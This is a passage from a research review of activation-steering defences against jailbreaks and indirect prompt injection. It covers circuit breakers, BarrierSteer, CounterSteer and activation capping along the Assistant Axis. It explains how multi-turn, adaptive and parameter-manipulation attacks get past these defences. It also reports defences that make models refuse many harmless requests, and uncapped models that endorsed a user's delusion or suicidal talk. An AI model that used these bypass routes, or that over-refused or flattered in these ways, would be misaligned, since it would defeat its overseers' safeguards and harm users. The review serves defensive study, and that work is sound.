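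To find out why the multi-turn jailbreaks worked, the researchers trained a probe on the protected model's activations to distinguish harmful answers to single messages from benign ones. It correctly classified 99.9% of the tokens in held-out examples. They then took five successful jailbreak conversations, which they had conducted by hand to be sure the answers were harmful, and ran each final answer through the model several times, varying only how much of the earlier conversation came before it. With the whole conversation included, the activations for the answer were closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones, but they shifted towards the harmful ones when the answer followed only a direct request for the same thing.

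The words of the answer were identical each time, so the internal state behind a harmful answer depends on how the attacker elicited it, contrary to the assumption behind Representation Rerouting. The fourth condition fails because the same harmful text can come from activations that the training never rerouted. Five conversations are enough to show that this can happen, but too few to estimate how often.

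The experiment also matters for circuit breakers that halt the model, since a probe with near-perfect accuracy on single messages largely missed harmful answers at the end of a conversation. None of these conversations was designed to disguise activations. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers who try to disguise them can often get harmful behaviour past defences that read activations, although on one complex task the disguise also made the model perform worse.

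Automated attacks have since caught up with human testers. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the defence and succeeded on 100% of their HarmBench tests against circuit breakers. They checked the successes by hand to exclude answers that had been wrongly scored. They compare this to earlier results in image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of attacks regularly failed against new ones.

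Representation Rerouting can reduce harmful answers to people who ask directly or copy an old jailbreak. It offers little protection against an attacker who can only write prompts but spends half an hour on each request.

### Steering defences from 2026

The newer steering defences are designed to adapt the edit to each input instead of making the same edit every time. AlphaSteer, a frequent baseline in the 2026 papers, learns a transformation that pushes the activations of harmful prompts towards refusal and leaves those of benign prompts nearly unchanged.

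Mitra compared five defence settings, including AlphaSteer, on seven models, but the errors in that paper's evaluation code mean its results cannot be used to rank them. *TERM* (November 2026) makes a narrower comparison between AlphaSteer and the TERM defence, which modifies the residual stream. It reports that, on six existing jailbreaks against Gemma 2 9B, AlphaSteer blocked 99% of attempts and TERM blocked 89%. AlphaSteer also refused 20.8% of the questions in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, while TERM refused 5.2%. These figures do not measure how well either defence stops an attacker who adapts to it.

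Even on fixed attacks, a defence's score depends heavily on which attacks it was trained on. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained AlphaSteer on Mistral-7B with examples from one family of jailbreaks and tested it on six. It scored 8.8% on the family used in training and averaged 32.3% on the other five, where lower is better. After training on all six, it scored between 1.8% and 8.2%. A low published score may therefore only reflect training on the attacks used in the test.

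Chen and colleagues designed their own defence to avoid this dependence. They train a small neural network *f* that gives every activation a score, with high scores for activations that lead to refusal. At runtime, the defence moves an activation uphill in several small steps:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\, \nabla f\left(h^{(k)}\right)$$

Here η is the step size and ∇*f* is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. This direction can differ between activations, so the method uses a field of steering vectors, whereas plain steering uses a single vector. Training makes the score steep around jailbroken activations and nearly flat around benign ones, so the edit barely moves the benign ones. The researchers simulate jailbroken activations directly instead of using jailbreak prompts. They repeatedly look for the simulated activations that the current field corrects worst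 and train the field on them.

On Mistral-7B, one standard automated attack had a StrongREJECT score of 63.3% without a defence and 7.1% with the field in place. The score rose to 12.6% when the attack could adapt to the defended model, and to 15.5% when the attacker could also use the steering network itself. StrongREJECT uses a small judge model to grade how harmful and specific each answer is, so these scores are not exact shares of successful attempts.

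The defence kept about 85% of its effect in the hardest of these tests, a better result than circuit breakers had against adaptive prompts. But Chen and colleagues ran the adaptive tests on only one model, with one family of gradient-based attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable against language models and recommend others, so the 15.5% is best read as a minimum for what a capable attacker could achieve. The field is also flat around benign activations, so like any gated defence, it does not act on attacks whose activations fall in that region.

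Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, ran a broader adaptive test, with several defences on four models. Their own method borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps machines such as robots within safe limits. A neural network *b* scores each activation, and a score of zero or more counts as safe. Between one token and the next, the activation moves by some step. If the score falls below zero, the defence replaces that step with *u*, the closest step that satisfies

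$$\nabla b(h) \cdot u \geq -\alpha\, b(h)$$

The left side estimates how much the step raises the score. If the score is −2, the step has to raise it by only 0.02 when α = 0.01, but by 2 when α = 1. An increase of 2 would bring the activation back to the edge of the safe region at once if the score rose linearly. The computation takes about 2.4 milliseconds for each token that needs steering. The method's theorem guarantees only that the activation moves towards what the network scores as safe. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee safe text if the network has learned the wrong boundary.

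The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first for a fixed set of nine attack methods and then for an adaptive attack.

| Model | No defence | Circuit breakers | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 / 70.0 | 9.9 / 56.0 | 0.0 / 53.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 / 74.0 | 30.2 / 66.0 | 0.8 / 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 / 72.0 | 6.7 / 68.0 | 1.3 / 1.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 / 62.0 | 23.9 / 49.3 | 0.7 / 24.8 |

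BarrierSteer blocked nearly all of the fixed attacks on all four models, but its training data came from the same nine attack methods, applied to different harmful requests. Only the adaptive attack was absent from training, and its success rate ranged from 1.6% to 53% across the models. On Gemma 2, the defence stopped every fixed attack but let through more than half of the adaptive ones. The Gemma 2 result also had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points over five training runs, so an operator who followed the same recipe could end up with a much stronger or much weaker defence, and the fixed test would not show which.

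On Llama 2, the much cruder defence of adding written safety reminders to the user's prompt did almost as well as BarrierSteer, cutting the success rate of adaptive attacks to 2%. The reminders also made the model refuse 68% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 43% under BarrierSteer and 42% with no defence. Attack success rates on Llama 2 may be low under both defences simply because the model is easily made to refuse.

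Simply adding a steering vector did little. On Ministral 8B, the fixed rate stayed at 51% and the adaptive rate rose from 74% to 78%. The circuit breakers in this comparison were also weak, leaving the fixed rates on Llama 2 and Qwen2 almost unchanged. Tran and colleagues trained these circuit breakers themselves, and those built by Zou and colleagues did much better against fixed attacks. The adaptive rates of 49% to 68% may therefore overstate how often adaptive attacks succeed against a well-trained circuit breaker, although the human testers and Nasr and colleagues reached similar or higher rates.

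### The price in refused harmless requests

Steering harder usually makes a model more resistant to attack, but Tran and colleagues found that it also made Qwen2 1.5B less useful. At their default strength of α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 24.8% of the time and the model refused 29.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. At α = 1, the attack succeeded only 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 76.9% of the harmless questions. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 55.7% to 37.8%, where guessing would give about 25%. Wolf and colleagues predicted this trade-off for additive steering, a less sophisticated method.

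Even the default setting reduced that model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 24.9% to 13.0%, though its MMLU score did not change. On the other three models, mathematics scores changed by less than two points.

General benchmarks can miss such damage because few of their questions are close to a harmful topic. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with prompts close to the harmful requests. It starts with 50 requests per model that had drawn a usable harmful answer, and for each one it adds 19 harmful variants, such as rewordings, and ten harmless neighbours. Five neighbours keep the form of the request but ask for something innocent, and five use its dangerous words in an innocent question. A good defence would refuse the harmful variants and answer the harmless neighbours.

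They tested four steering methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

- Always-on addition of a refusal direction raised refusals of harmful requests on Gemma 3 4B from 18% to 87%. The share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell from 99% to 28%.
- A gated version, which adds the direction only when activations match a certain pattern, cost Llama 3.1 8B just 0.07 points on MMLU. The share of harmless neighbours answered still fell from 97% to 71%.
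- AlphaSteer on Qwen2.5 3B had one of the best balances, with 93% of harmful requests refused and 94% of harmless neighbours answered. On Mistral 7B it refused only 73% of harmful requests and cost ten points on MMLU.

These neighbouring prompts are a severe test. Most people would rarely write anything like them, but nurses, locksmiths and security engineers might do so every day.

Nobody adapted the harmful variants to the defence, but the best method for each model still failed to refuse between 4% and 12% of them. An attacker who can retry needs only one variant that works. Some of the replies that weren't refusals may have been useless to an attacker, though, since the test counts refusals and does not grade the answers.

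General benchmarks also failed to show how often models refuse harmless questions in the early results for Representation Rerouting, where scores on MT-Bench and Open LLM barely moved. Chen and colleagues gave models with circuit breakers harmless questions from OR-Bench, which are designed to be close to the boundary of what a model should refuse. Llama-3-8B refused 7% of them without the defence and 49% with it. Mistral-7B went from 2% to 83%. With the learned steering field, Llama-3-8B refused 17% and Mistral-7B refused 21%.

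Li and colleagues' testers similarly reported that, in conversation, the rerouted model broke into gibberish at certain words, and that one such reply spoiled the rest of the conversation. One tester complained that a general medical question could trigger the gibberish as soon as the answer mentioned disease. Some of the model's resistance to attack evidently came from avoiding whole subjects.

Tran and colleagues, by contrast, found that circuit breakers changed the refusal rate on XSTest by less than seven points on every model. Their circuit breakers also stopped fewer attacks, so they may have disturbed the models less overall. XSTest would be a poor test of the original circuit breakers, because Zou and colleagues included it in their retain set.

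### What small models and automated judges can show

Almost all of this evidence comes from open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading commercial models of 2026. Small models are useful for this research because anyone can install a defence on them, give the attacker full knowledge of it, and train the defence several times to see how much the results vary. Tran and colleagues discovered how unstable their method was on Gemma 2 only because they did five runs per model.

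The success rates do not transfer to other models. In the same study, the fixed attacks succeeded against unprotected models between 6% and 51% of the time, even though three of the four models were similar in size. Commercial models also differ in their refusal training and usually have text filters around them. They may represent harmfulness more clearly, which would help a probe or a steering field, or in more varied ways, which would hinder them, but we cannot tell which from experiments on small models.

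We learn more from a defence's failures than from its successes. If people using only a chat window can get past a defence on an 8-billion-parameter model, the idea behind the defence does not by itself guarantee safety, and a developer who uses it on a larger model needs separate evidence that it works there. If adaptive attacks rarely succeed against a defended small model, that is little more than a reason to try the defence on a larger one.

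Automated judges are a second source of uncertainty, and their mistakes depend on the attack. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human reviewers. On answers to automated attacks, GPT-4o missed no harmful answers in their sample but often accepted incomplete or irrelevant ones as successful jailbreaks. On conversations with human attackers, it rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had accepted. Relying on GPT-4o alone would therefore have overstated the success of automated attacks and understated that of human attackers. In *PatchBench*, the model that identified refusals agreed with the majority of human raters on 92.6% of 202 responses, and it missed refusals more often than it labeled other responses as refusals.

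Errors of this size do not threaten the main findings, because they cannot explain the difference between 8.3% and 51.7% for Representation Rerouting, or between 0% and 53% for BarrierSteer on Gemma 2. But they do make small differences between defences meaningless. On Llama-3-8B, for example, Chen and colleagues report average scores of 3.85% for circuit breakers and 4.01% for their steering field, which are too close to show that either defence is better. Judging is harder still if an adaptive attacker uses the judge's score as a guide, because the search may then find harmless answers that the judge marks as harmful.

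The human test of Cygnet comes closest to commercial conditions, because the testers attacked a model that a company was serving through its own API. They could send any number of messages within the 30 minutes, which a customer might not be able to do, and Li and colleagues suggest that future defences could limit this number. However, the testers had to work through 240 requests, whereas a malicious user may care about only one and spend days on it.

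## An experiment with instructions hidden in retrieved text

Agents read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions to the model in any of them. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced this attack, called indirect prompt injection. The attacker publishes the text and waits for an agent to retrieve it, without ever talking to the agent.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London. While comparing hotels, the agent reads a review containing an instruction to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The agent may obey it, even though the user didn't write it and may never see it. Both bookings are example tasks from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents. The agent is vulnerable because the request and the review reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and language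 models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

CounterSteer, which Russinovich published in September 2026, steers a model away from treating retrieved text as instructions. It makes a good case study because its tests include several attackers who adapt to the defence, and Russinovich investigated why some attacks still worked.

### How the recipe finds a direction

Each model needs its own direction, which can be found in five steps. The first is to write many versions of the same episode, keeping the task and the document fixed while varying the injected instruction's wording, what it requests and how much authority it claims. In some versions, the user has also told the agent to follow the document. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, 24 samples, each in 24 versions, gave 576 episodes. The model follows some of the injections and resists others.

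The second step finds a candidate direction at each layer in the usual way, by taking the difference between the average activations on the injected text of followed and resisted injections. Russinovich first centres the activations within each group of episodes that share a sample, so that the direction cannot simply encode the document's topic.

The third step is to screen the candidate directions. A good candidate should be similar when fitted on separate parts of the data. It should also distinguish followed from resisted injections at a level of claimed authority absent from the data used to fit it. These checks only rank the candidates. For GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, agreement between directions fitted on separate parts of the data was only 0.31 to 0.33, below the recipe's reference value of 0.70, but the model's direction passed the later tests.

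The fourth step tests whether the direction causally affects how often the model follows injections. Subtracting the direction must make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it must make the model follow more. The test includes adding the direction because almost any strong disturbance could reduce successful attacks by making the model worse at everything. For the same reason, a direction fails if it makes the model stop acting. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction raised the attack success rate from 13.5% to 55.8%. Russinovich could not run this half of the test on Gemma 4 31B, which already followed every injection in the test set. A "prohibition" direction failed the test because steering with it left the success rate unchanged at about 30%.

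In the last step, Russinovich refits the surviving direction on the full set of contrasts and applies it at a few layers, at a strength that leaves the model able to perform its tasks.

A simpler defence would steer only along a "role direction", which represents who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) argues that models internally represent injected text as coming from the speaker it imitates, such as the user. Steering along the role direction changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b, where the deployed direction has a small component along it. On Qwen3-30B, the direction found from the model's behaviour worked but the role direction had no effect, so the simpler defence would have failed there.

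### An edit that is always on

CounterSteer replaces each activation *h* in a tool result with

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \cdot \frac{h - \alpha\sigma d}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma d \rVert}$$

Here *d* is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the activations' components along *d* in the fitting data, and α is the dose. The formula restores the activation's original length, so the edit only rotates it.

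The edit rotates longer activations less. If *h* has length 10 and is at right angles to *d*, and ασ is 5, the edit turns it by about 27 degrees. At length 12.5, the same edit turns it by 22 degrees. An attacker who could lengthen the activations could therefore weaken the defence. In one test, weakening the dose by this amount raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 59.6%. But none of the 14 kinds of text that Russinovich tried lengthened the injected instruction's activations by more than 0.6%.

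The edit is always on, so unlike a gated defence it has no detector for an attacker to evade. Detectors may also respond to the presence of an injection rather than to its success. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of reading injections from a model's internals. On a Qwen model, a probe trained to recognise injected prompts had an AUROC (0.5 is chance) of 0.90 for attacks that failed but only 0.64 for attacks that succeeded. A measure of how far attention had moved away from the user's instruction scored 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones. A model can evidently represent an injection without following it, and the attacks that are easiest to detect may be the ones that would have failed anyway.

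CounterSteer edits only tool results, because that is where this attacker can write. Applying it to the user's message could make the model ignore the user. The software that runs an agent already records where each tool result begins and ends, so the defence can work without identifying suspicious sentences. It acts while the model processes its input, before the model generates output, and adds no measurable delay. A prompt with no tool results gives exactly the same output as it would without the defence. If a user pastes text from a malicious page into their own message, CounterSteer does not edit it.

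### Results on five models

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in simulated settings such as an office, a bank and a travel agency. Combining them with attackers' goals gives 629 test cases. Code checks what happened in the simulation, for example which hotel the agent booked, so the scores don't depend on a judge model. Russinovich used the same 180 cases for every model. The compromise rate is the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task. Benign utility is the completion rate on ordinary tasks with the defence on and no attack, as a percentage of the undefended model's rate.

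| Model | Parameters | Compromise rate, no defence | Compromise rate, CounterSteer | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | about 106 billion | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |

Llama 3.1 8B completed only 13 to 15 of 56 ordinary tasks even without a defence, so it had little utility to lose. The utility figure for gpt-oss-20b treats unusual spaces and hyphens in its output as ordinary ones; without that correction, it is 85.2%. A human reader would probably not notice such characters, but they might affect software that processes the agent's output. GLM-4.5-Air lost no utility on AgentDojo but kept only 78.8% on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

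Russinovich also ran single-exchange tests with instructions hidden in web pages. In a tool hijack, the injection makes the agent use a tool that the attacker chose, as in the Paris booking. On both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, hijacks succeeded 98% of the time without the defence and in none of 52 cases with it. But in tests of hijacks over several turns on GLM-4.5-Air, the defence only reduced the success rate from 94.8% to 78.1%.

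### Attackers who adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, but *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated attacker that revises them. Over six rounds, a language model rewrites the injected text based on how often the agent obeyed the previous version. It has no access to the agent's weights or to information about which defence is running. Someone who publishes web pages could do much the same, for instance by injecting instructions to send payments and counting how many arrive.

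Against this attacker, CounterSteer reduced the success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. Of the 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b, the attacker's starting texts accounted for 14.7 points, and six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%. Russinovich considers this model's undefended rate too low to distinguish between defences, but a seven-point drop is still poor protection. The two other models had no adaptive tests.

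A better-informed attacker knew the exact direction and dose, and used the internals of the defended gpt-oss-20b to optimise the injected text. This white-box attack achieved a tool hijack in 2 of 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 13%. The attack may also have been weak, because the optimised texts worked less often than plain injections on the undefended model (22 cases against 26). White-box attacks on circuit breakers had similarly low success rates until Schwinn and Geisler improved the attack and reached 100%.

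The largest test used attacks written by people. Participants in a public competition called LLMail-Inject submitted more than 461,000 attacks on an email assistant. Russinovich replayed the 2,018 different texts that had fully succeeded, in 2,052 episodes. On gpt-oss-20b, only 128 episodes succeeded without CounterSteer, and none succeeded with it. The participants had written the texts for other models, and the competition's prompt included warnings about injections. When Russinovich removed those warnings in a sample of 256 episodes, the undefended success rate rose from 7% to 25%. The attacks were old, and the test did not include people trying to defeat CounterSteer.

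Russinovich did not test some stronger attacks, such as running the automated attacker for more than six rounds or optimising a text to minimise its component along the direction. Given the formula, the second is the most obvious attack to try.

### Attacks that alter a detail

CounterSteer does much worse when the attacker changes only a detail of the agent's action, which Russinovich calls parameter manipulation. In the hotel example, the agent would book the right hotel in London but enter an arrival date that it found in the malicious review. The tool call is legitimate except for one argument (a value the agent fills in), which comes from the attacker.

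Russinovich tried 24 wordings of a parameter manipulation injection on each of 18 development samples, which were set aside for tuning rather than the final test. At least one wording worked on 13 of the 18 samples. The same search for tool hijacks succeeded on only 3. CounterSteer still reduced the success rate of individual parameter manipulation attempts from 71% to 30%. Under a stricter count, which required the attacker's exact text to appear in the tool call, the attack succeeded on only one of the 18 samples.

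The reason seems to be that the model makes this decision later. Russinovich trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would adopt the attacker's value. The probes did little better than chance on the activations of the injected text (AUROC 0.53) and no better on the tokens between that text and the start of the answer. They reached 0.82 to 0.90 at the point where the model writes the value into the tool call. The models in these tests reason in writing before they act. In successful attacks, the model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning, then adopted it, and wrote the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its output.

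An edit to the retrieved text therefore comes too early to remove the decision directly. The attacker's value can reach the tool call through the model's own reasoning, so the fourth condition for stopping an adversary is not met. However, the decision could be present earlier in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

Adding an edit at the later point did not help. Russinovich steered every generated token along a direction found where the model writes the value, at the highest dose that still let the agent act. On a separate set of 65 cases, four attacks succeeded with this extra steering and five without it. With both edits in place, the search over wordings still succeeded on 11 of the 18 samples.

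### When the user hands over the decision

Some users tell an agent to do whatever a document says. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out every task on a to-do list at a web address. If an attacker has added a task to the list, an agent that performs it is arguably doing what the user asked. Russinovich calls this delegated authority and leaves it outside the defence's scope. The internal signal that CounterSteer suppresses is weak or absent in these cases, because the permission to obey comes from the user's message, which the edit doesn't change.

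Many of the compromises that CounterSteer fails to prevent on AgentDojo occur when the user's request gives authority to retrieved text, as it does in 36 of the 180 cases. On gpt-oss-20b, CounterSteer reduced compromises from 29 to 14 in these cases, and from 55 to none in the 141 other cases with a valid result. Russinovich divided the cases this way only after looking at the failures, which usually makes such a result less convincing. But the division depends only on the user's request and is the same for every defence.

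Ma and colleagues independently found the same weakness. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the retrieved text, compared with 43% to 64% when the request was more specific. Adaptive attacks on CounterSteer succeeded most often in the banking setting, at 46%. Users there ask the agent to pay whatever a bill says, so an attack can work by supplying false information, without any instruction for the defence to suppress.

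### The cost of reasoning about steered text

An agent has to understand the text it retrieves even if it should not obey it, and the edit interferes with that understanding. To measure the effect, Russinovich put standard test questions inside tool results, so that gpt-oss-20b read them with the edit applied. Accuracy on school mathematics did not fall. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell from 81.0% to 70.2%, and the score on a test of following detailed instructions fell from 67.2% to 52.0%. Few agents have to answer test questions from a tool, but many have to compare options in a document, such as prices or contract terms.

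Summaries also suffered, but less than the raw scores suggest. A judge model found 38.5% of gpt-oss-20b's summaries of harmless web pages equivalent to those it wrote without the defence. But when the undefended model summarised the same pages again, the judge found only 46.2% equivalent, so most of the difference was ordinary variation in wording. Across four such comparisons, steering lowered the share judged equivalent by about 7 to 9 percentage points.

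Finding a better direction might not reduce the loss of benign utility. In an earlier run with a shorter output limit, edits of the same strength along two random directions lowered benign utility by 22 and 27 points, compared with 14.5 for the real direction. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the size of the edit. A smaller edit does less damage but lets more attacks succeed.

### Rival defences

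Russinovich compared CounterSteer with other defences on the same cases. PIGuard and PromptGuard-2 are separate classifiers that delete suspicious tool results. Spotlighting marks retrieved text in the prompt and tells the model not to obey it. CachePrune removes parts of the model's stored computation for the retrieved text. SecAlign fine-tunes the model to ignore injections.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced AGRI, the closest rival, in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes on eight models to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, and reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on unfamiliar attacks and tasks. Yet the models often followed the injections. In 47% of 634 flagged turns on Qwen3-8B, the model's reasoning explicitly identified the risk, but the model took no defensive action. AGRI therefore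 starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injections when its probe flags one.

The table gives results on gpt-oss-20b. The adaptive column is the success rate of Ma and colleagues' automated attacker.

| Defence | AgentDojo compromise rate | Benign utility | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 67.3% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 17.5% |
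| AGRI | 6.2% | 78.0% | 14.3% |
| SecAlign | not comparable | 90.4% | 16.0% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 88.7% | 30.5% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 52.7% |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 92.5% | 58.5% |

CounterSteer's figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from a separate run. PIGuard is the most secure on fixed attacks, but it also deletes more than half of the harmless tool results. PromptGuard-2 does not disrupt ordinary work, but it gives little protection once the attacker adapts. CounterSteer is one of the better compromises between security and preserving ordinary work.

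The comparison with AGRI is closer than the table suggests. Russinovich had to rebuild AGRI from its published description, and his version lost 22% of benign utility on gpt-oss-20b. Dong and colleagues' own test on the same model, with a different selection of tasks, found a similar gain in security but a utility loss of only about 5%. On Qwen3-30B, even Russinovich's version lost no benign utility, and its compromise rate under fixed attacks was 10.0%, against 7.2% for CounterSteer. CounterSteer's clearest advantage is under adaptive attacks on that model, which succeeded 18.8% of the time, against 41.1% for AGRI. In many of those failures, the probe flagged the attack and the added reasoning appeared, but the model carried out the attack anyway.

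SecAlign matched CounterSteer on AgentDojo in an earlier run with a shorter output limit, where SecAlign was compromised in 9 of 180 cases and CounterSteer in 12. It was also the only tested defence that resisted parameter manipulation, which succeeded on 1 of 18 samples against SecAlign and 13 against CounterSteer. But the wordings in that search came from families that SecAlign had seen in training. *CoDeL* (2026) gives reason to doubt that such results carry over to other wordings. It rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks to look less like open commands while keeping the attacker's goal. The rewritten attacks succeeded more often against defences that had stopped most of the originals. One of these defences was Meta-SecAlign, a later model from the same line of work as SecAlign, against which the originals had succeeded only 6.2% of the time.

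Other defences restrict what the agent can do, regardless of how the model interprets the text. ROPE allows a sensitive value into a tool call only if it came from the user or from a source the user named. CaMeL tracks how information flows from untrusted text to actions. In Ma and colleagues' tests on other models, ROPE resisted the adaptive attacker and reduced benign utility by at most 7 points. CaMeL was the most secure overall but reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most on four of five models. These systems require changes to the software around the model, and ROPE depends on correctly specified rules about which values to guard. Checking where values come from addresses the attacks that CounterSteer handles worst, so Russinovich recommends combining the two approaches, but did not test this.

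## Experiments with ordinary users and no attacker

Most people who use a language model aren't trying to defeat its safeguards. For them, an intervention only has to work in ordinary conversations without making the model worse in some other way. The best evidence that an intervention can help them comes from work on the Assistant Axis. Researchers have also found evidence of harm in audits. When they steered models for innocent purposes, such as tidier formatting, the models refused fewer dangerous requests.

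### How researchers found the axis

Lu and colleagues computed the axis for three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The axis is the average activation of a model's ordinary answers minus that of its role-played ones. Each model gave 1,200 answers in each of the 275 roles. A judge model checked whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded the ones that weren't. They then averaged the activations over each role's remaining answers to get a vector for that role.

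Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, provided a check that did not assume the assistant was special. In all three models, the main direction among the same role vectors ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the model's ordinary character sat almost at the consultant end. At each model's middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis (identical directions would have a similarity of 1). The axis is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the subtraction.

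Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Without steering, it gave its real name. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma began writing mystical, poetic prose. Pushing the models towards the assistant end made them give fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign a persona. They usually still discussed the topic but took the discussion in a harmless direction, and outright refusals rose only slightly.

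### Which conversations cause drift

To see how models move along the axis in longer conversations, Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In coding and writing, the models stayed within their normal range. They moved well away from it when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own awareness. This happened in all three models tested, whichever model played the user.

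A model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, rather than on the slow slide that "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. Each message also reflects the conversation so far, however. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models in character. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it.

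### What capping changed

Activation capping, the floor clamp described earlier, keeps a model near the assistant end of the axis, where harmful answers were very rare. Lu and colleagues tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of 912,000 samples of the models answering as themselves or in a role, and chose the 25th. Capping worked best in the second half of both models, at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

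The 25th percentile is also close to the average position of the models' ordinary answers. If those answers spread evenly around their average, the cap adjusts about half of them, though only slightly. That would be more interference than a limit on unusual behaviour suggests. Anthropic, which develops Claude and supported the research through its fellows programme, describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour alone. The adjustments didn't measurably hurt performance, which is a better argument for capping.

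The researchers measured harm with 1,100 prompts, each combining a persona-based jailbreak with a harmful question, across 44 categories of harm. Without an intervention, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same questions without a jailbreak drew harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary. The researchers chose the capping setting by comparing many settings on these same prompts and benchmarks, so the higher figure may be a little optimistic.

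Because the 60% reduction is relative, it would still leave 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working, given the starting rates above. The prompts came from an existing collection and nobody revised them to get past the cap, so the result is weak evidence about how the cap would fare against a determined attacker. It is better evidence that the cap would help when someone stumbles into a role-play or pastes in a prompt they found online.

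The replayed conversations are closer to ordinary use. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen answered cautiously at first, but later told the user that they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. When Lu and colleagues sent the same user messages to the capped model, it did not endorse the delusion, and it discussed AI consciousness in more measured terms.

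In another conversation, a user in distress grew attached to Llama, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and then spoke of leaving the world behind. Without capping, Llama endorsed the idea and did not treat it as an emergency. With capping, Llama suggested earlier in the conversation that the user seek contact with other people, and it treated the later messages as signs of serious distress. In a similar conversation with Qwen, the user confided a traumatic experience and withdrew from others. Without capping, Qwen promised to be the user's companion forever. Capping improved this conversation too.

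These cases show that editing activations can change what a vulnerable person would read. But each case is a single conversation, and the researchers don't claim that the capped answers were the best way to respond. The replays also keep the user's messages the same, however the model replies. A real person who received a more careful reply early on might have calmed down, or become frustrated and pushed harder, and only a test with live conversations could show which.

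The findings are also limited to three open-weight models, all well behind the commercial frontier, and the researchers tested capping on only two of them. None used step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers had switched off in Qwen. A reasoning model writes at length before it answers, so it has more text in which to leave its usual character or return to it. Lu and colleagues also doubt that one straight line captures everything about the assistant character, and they say that making capping practical for real products is still an open problem.

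### Drift in long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent, which may work for hours on one task. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from programmers who agreed to share them. Their main comparison used a session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They copied the session at up to 12 points and, in each copy, asked the model questions unrelated to the work, such as what its favourite programming language was. They never added these questions to the original session, so asking them at one point could not affect the answers at the next.

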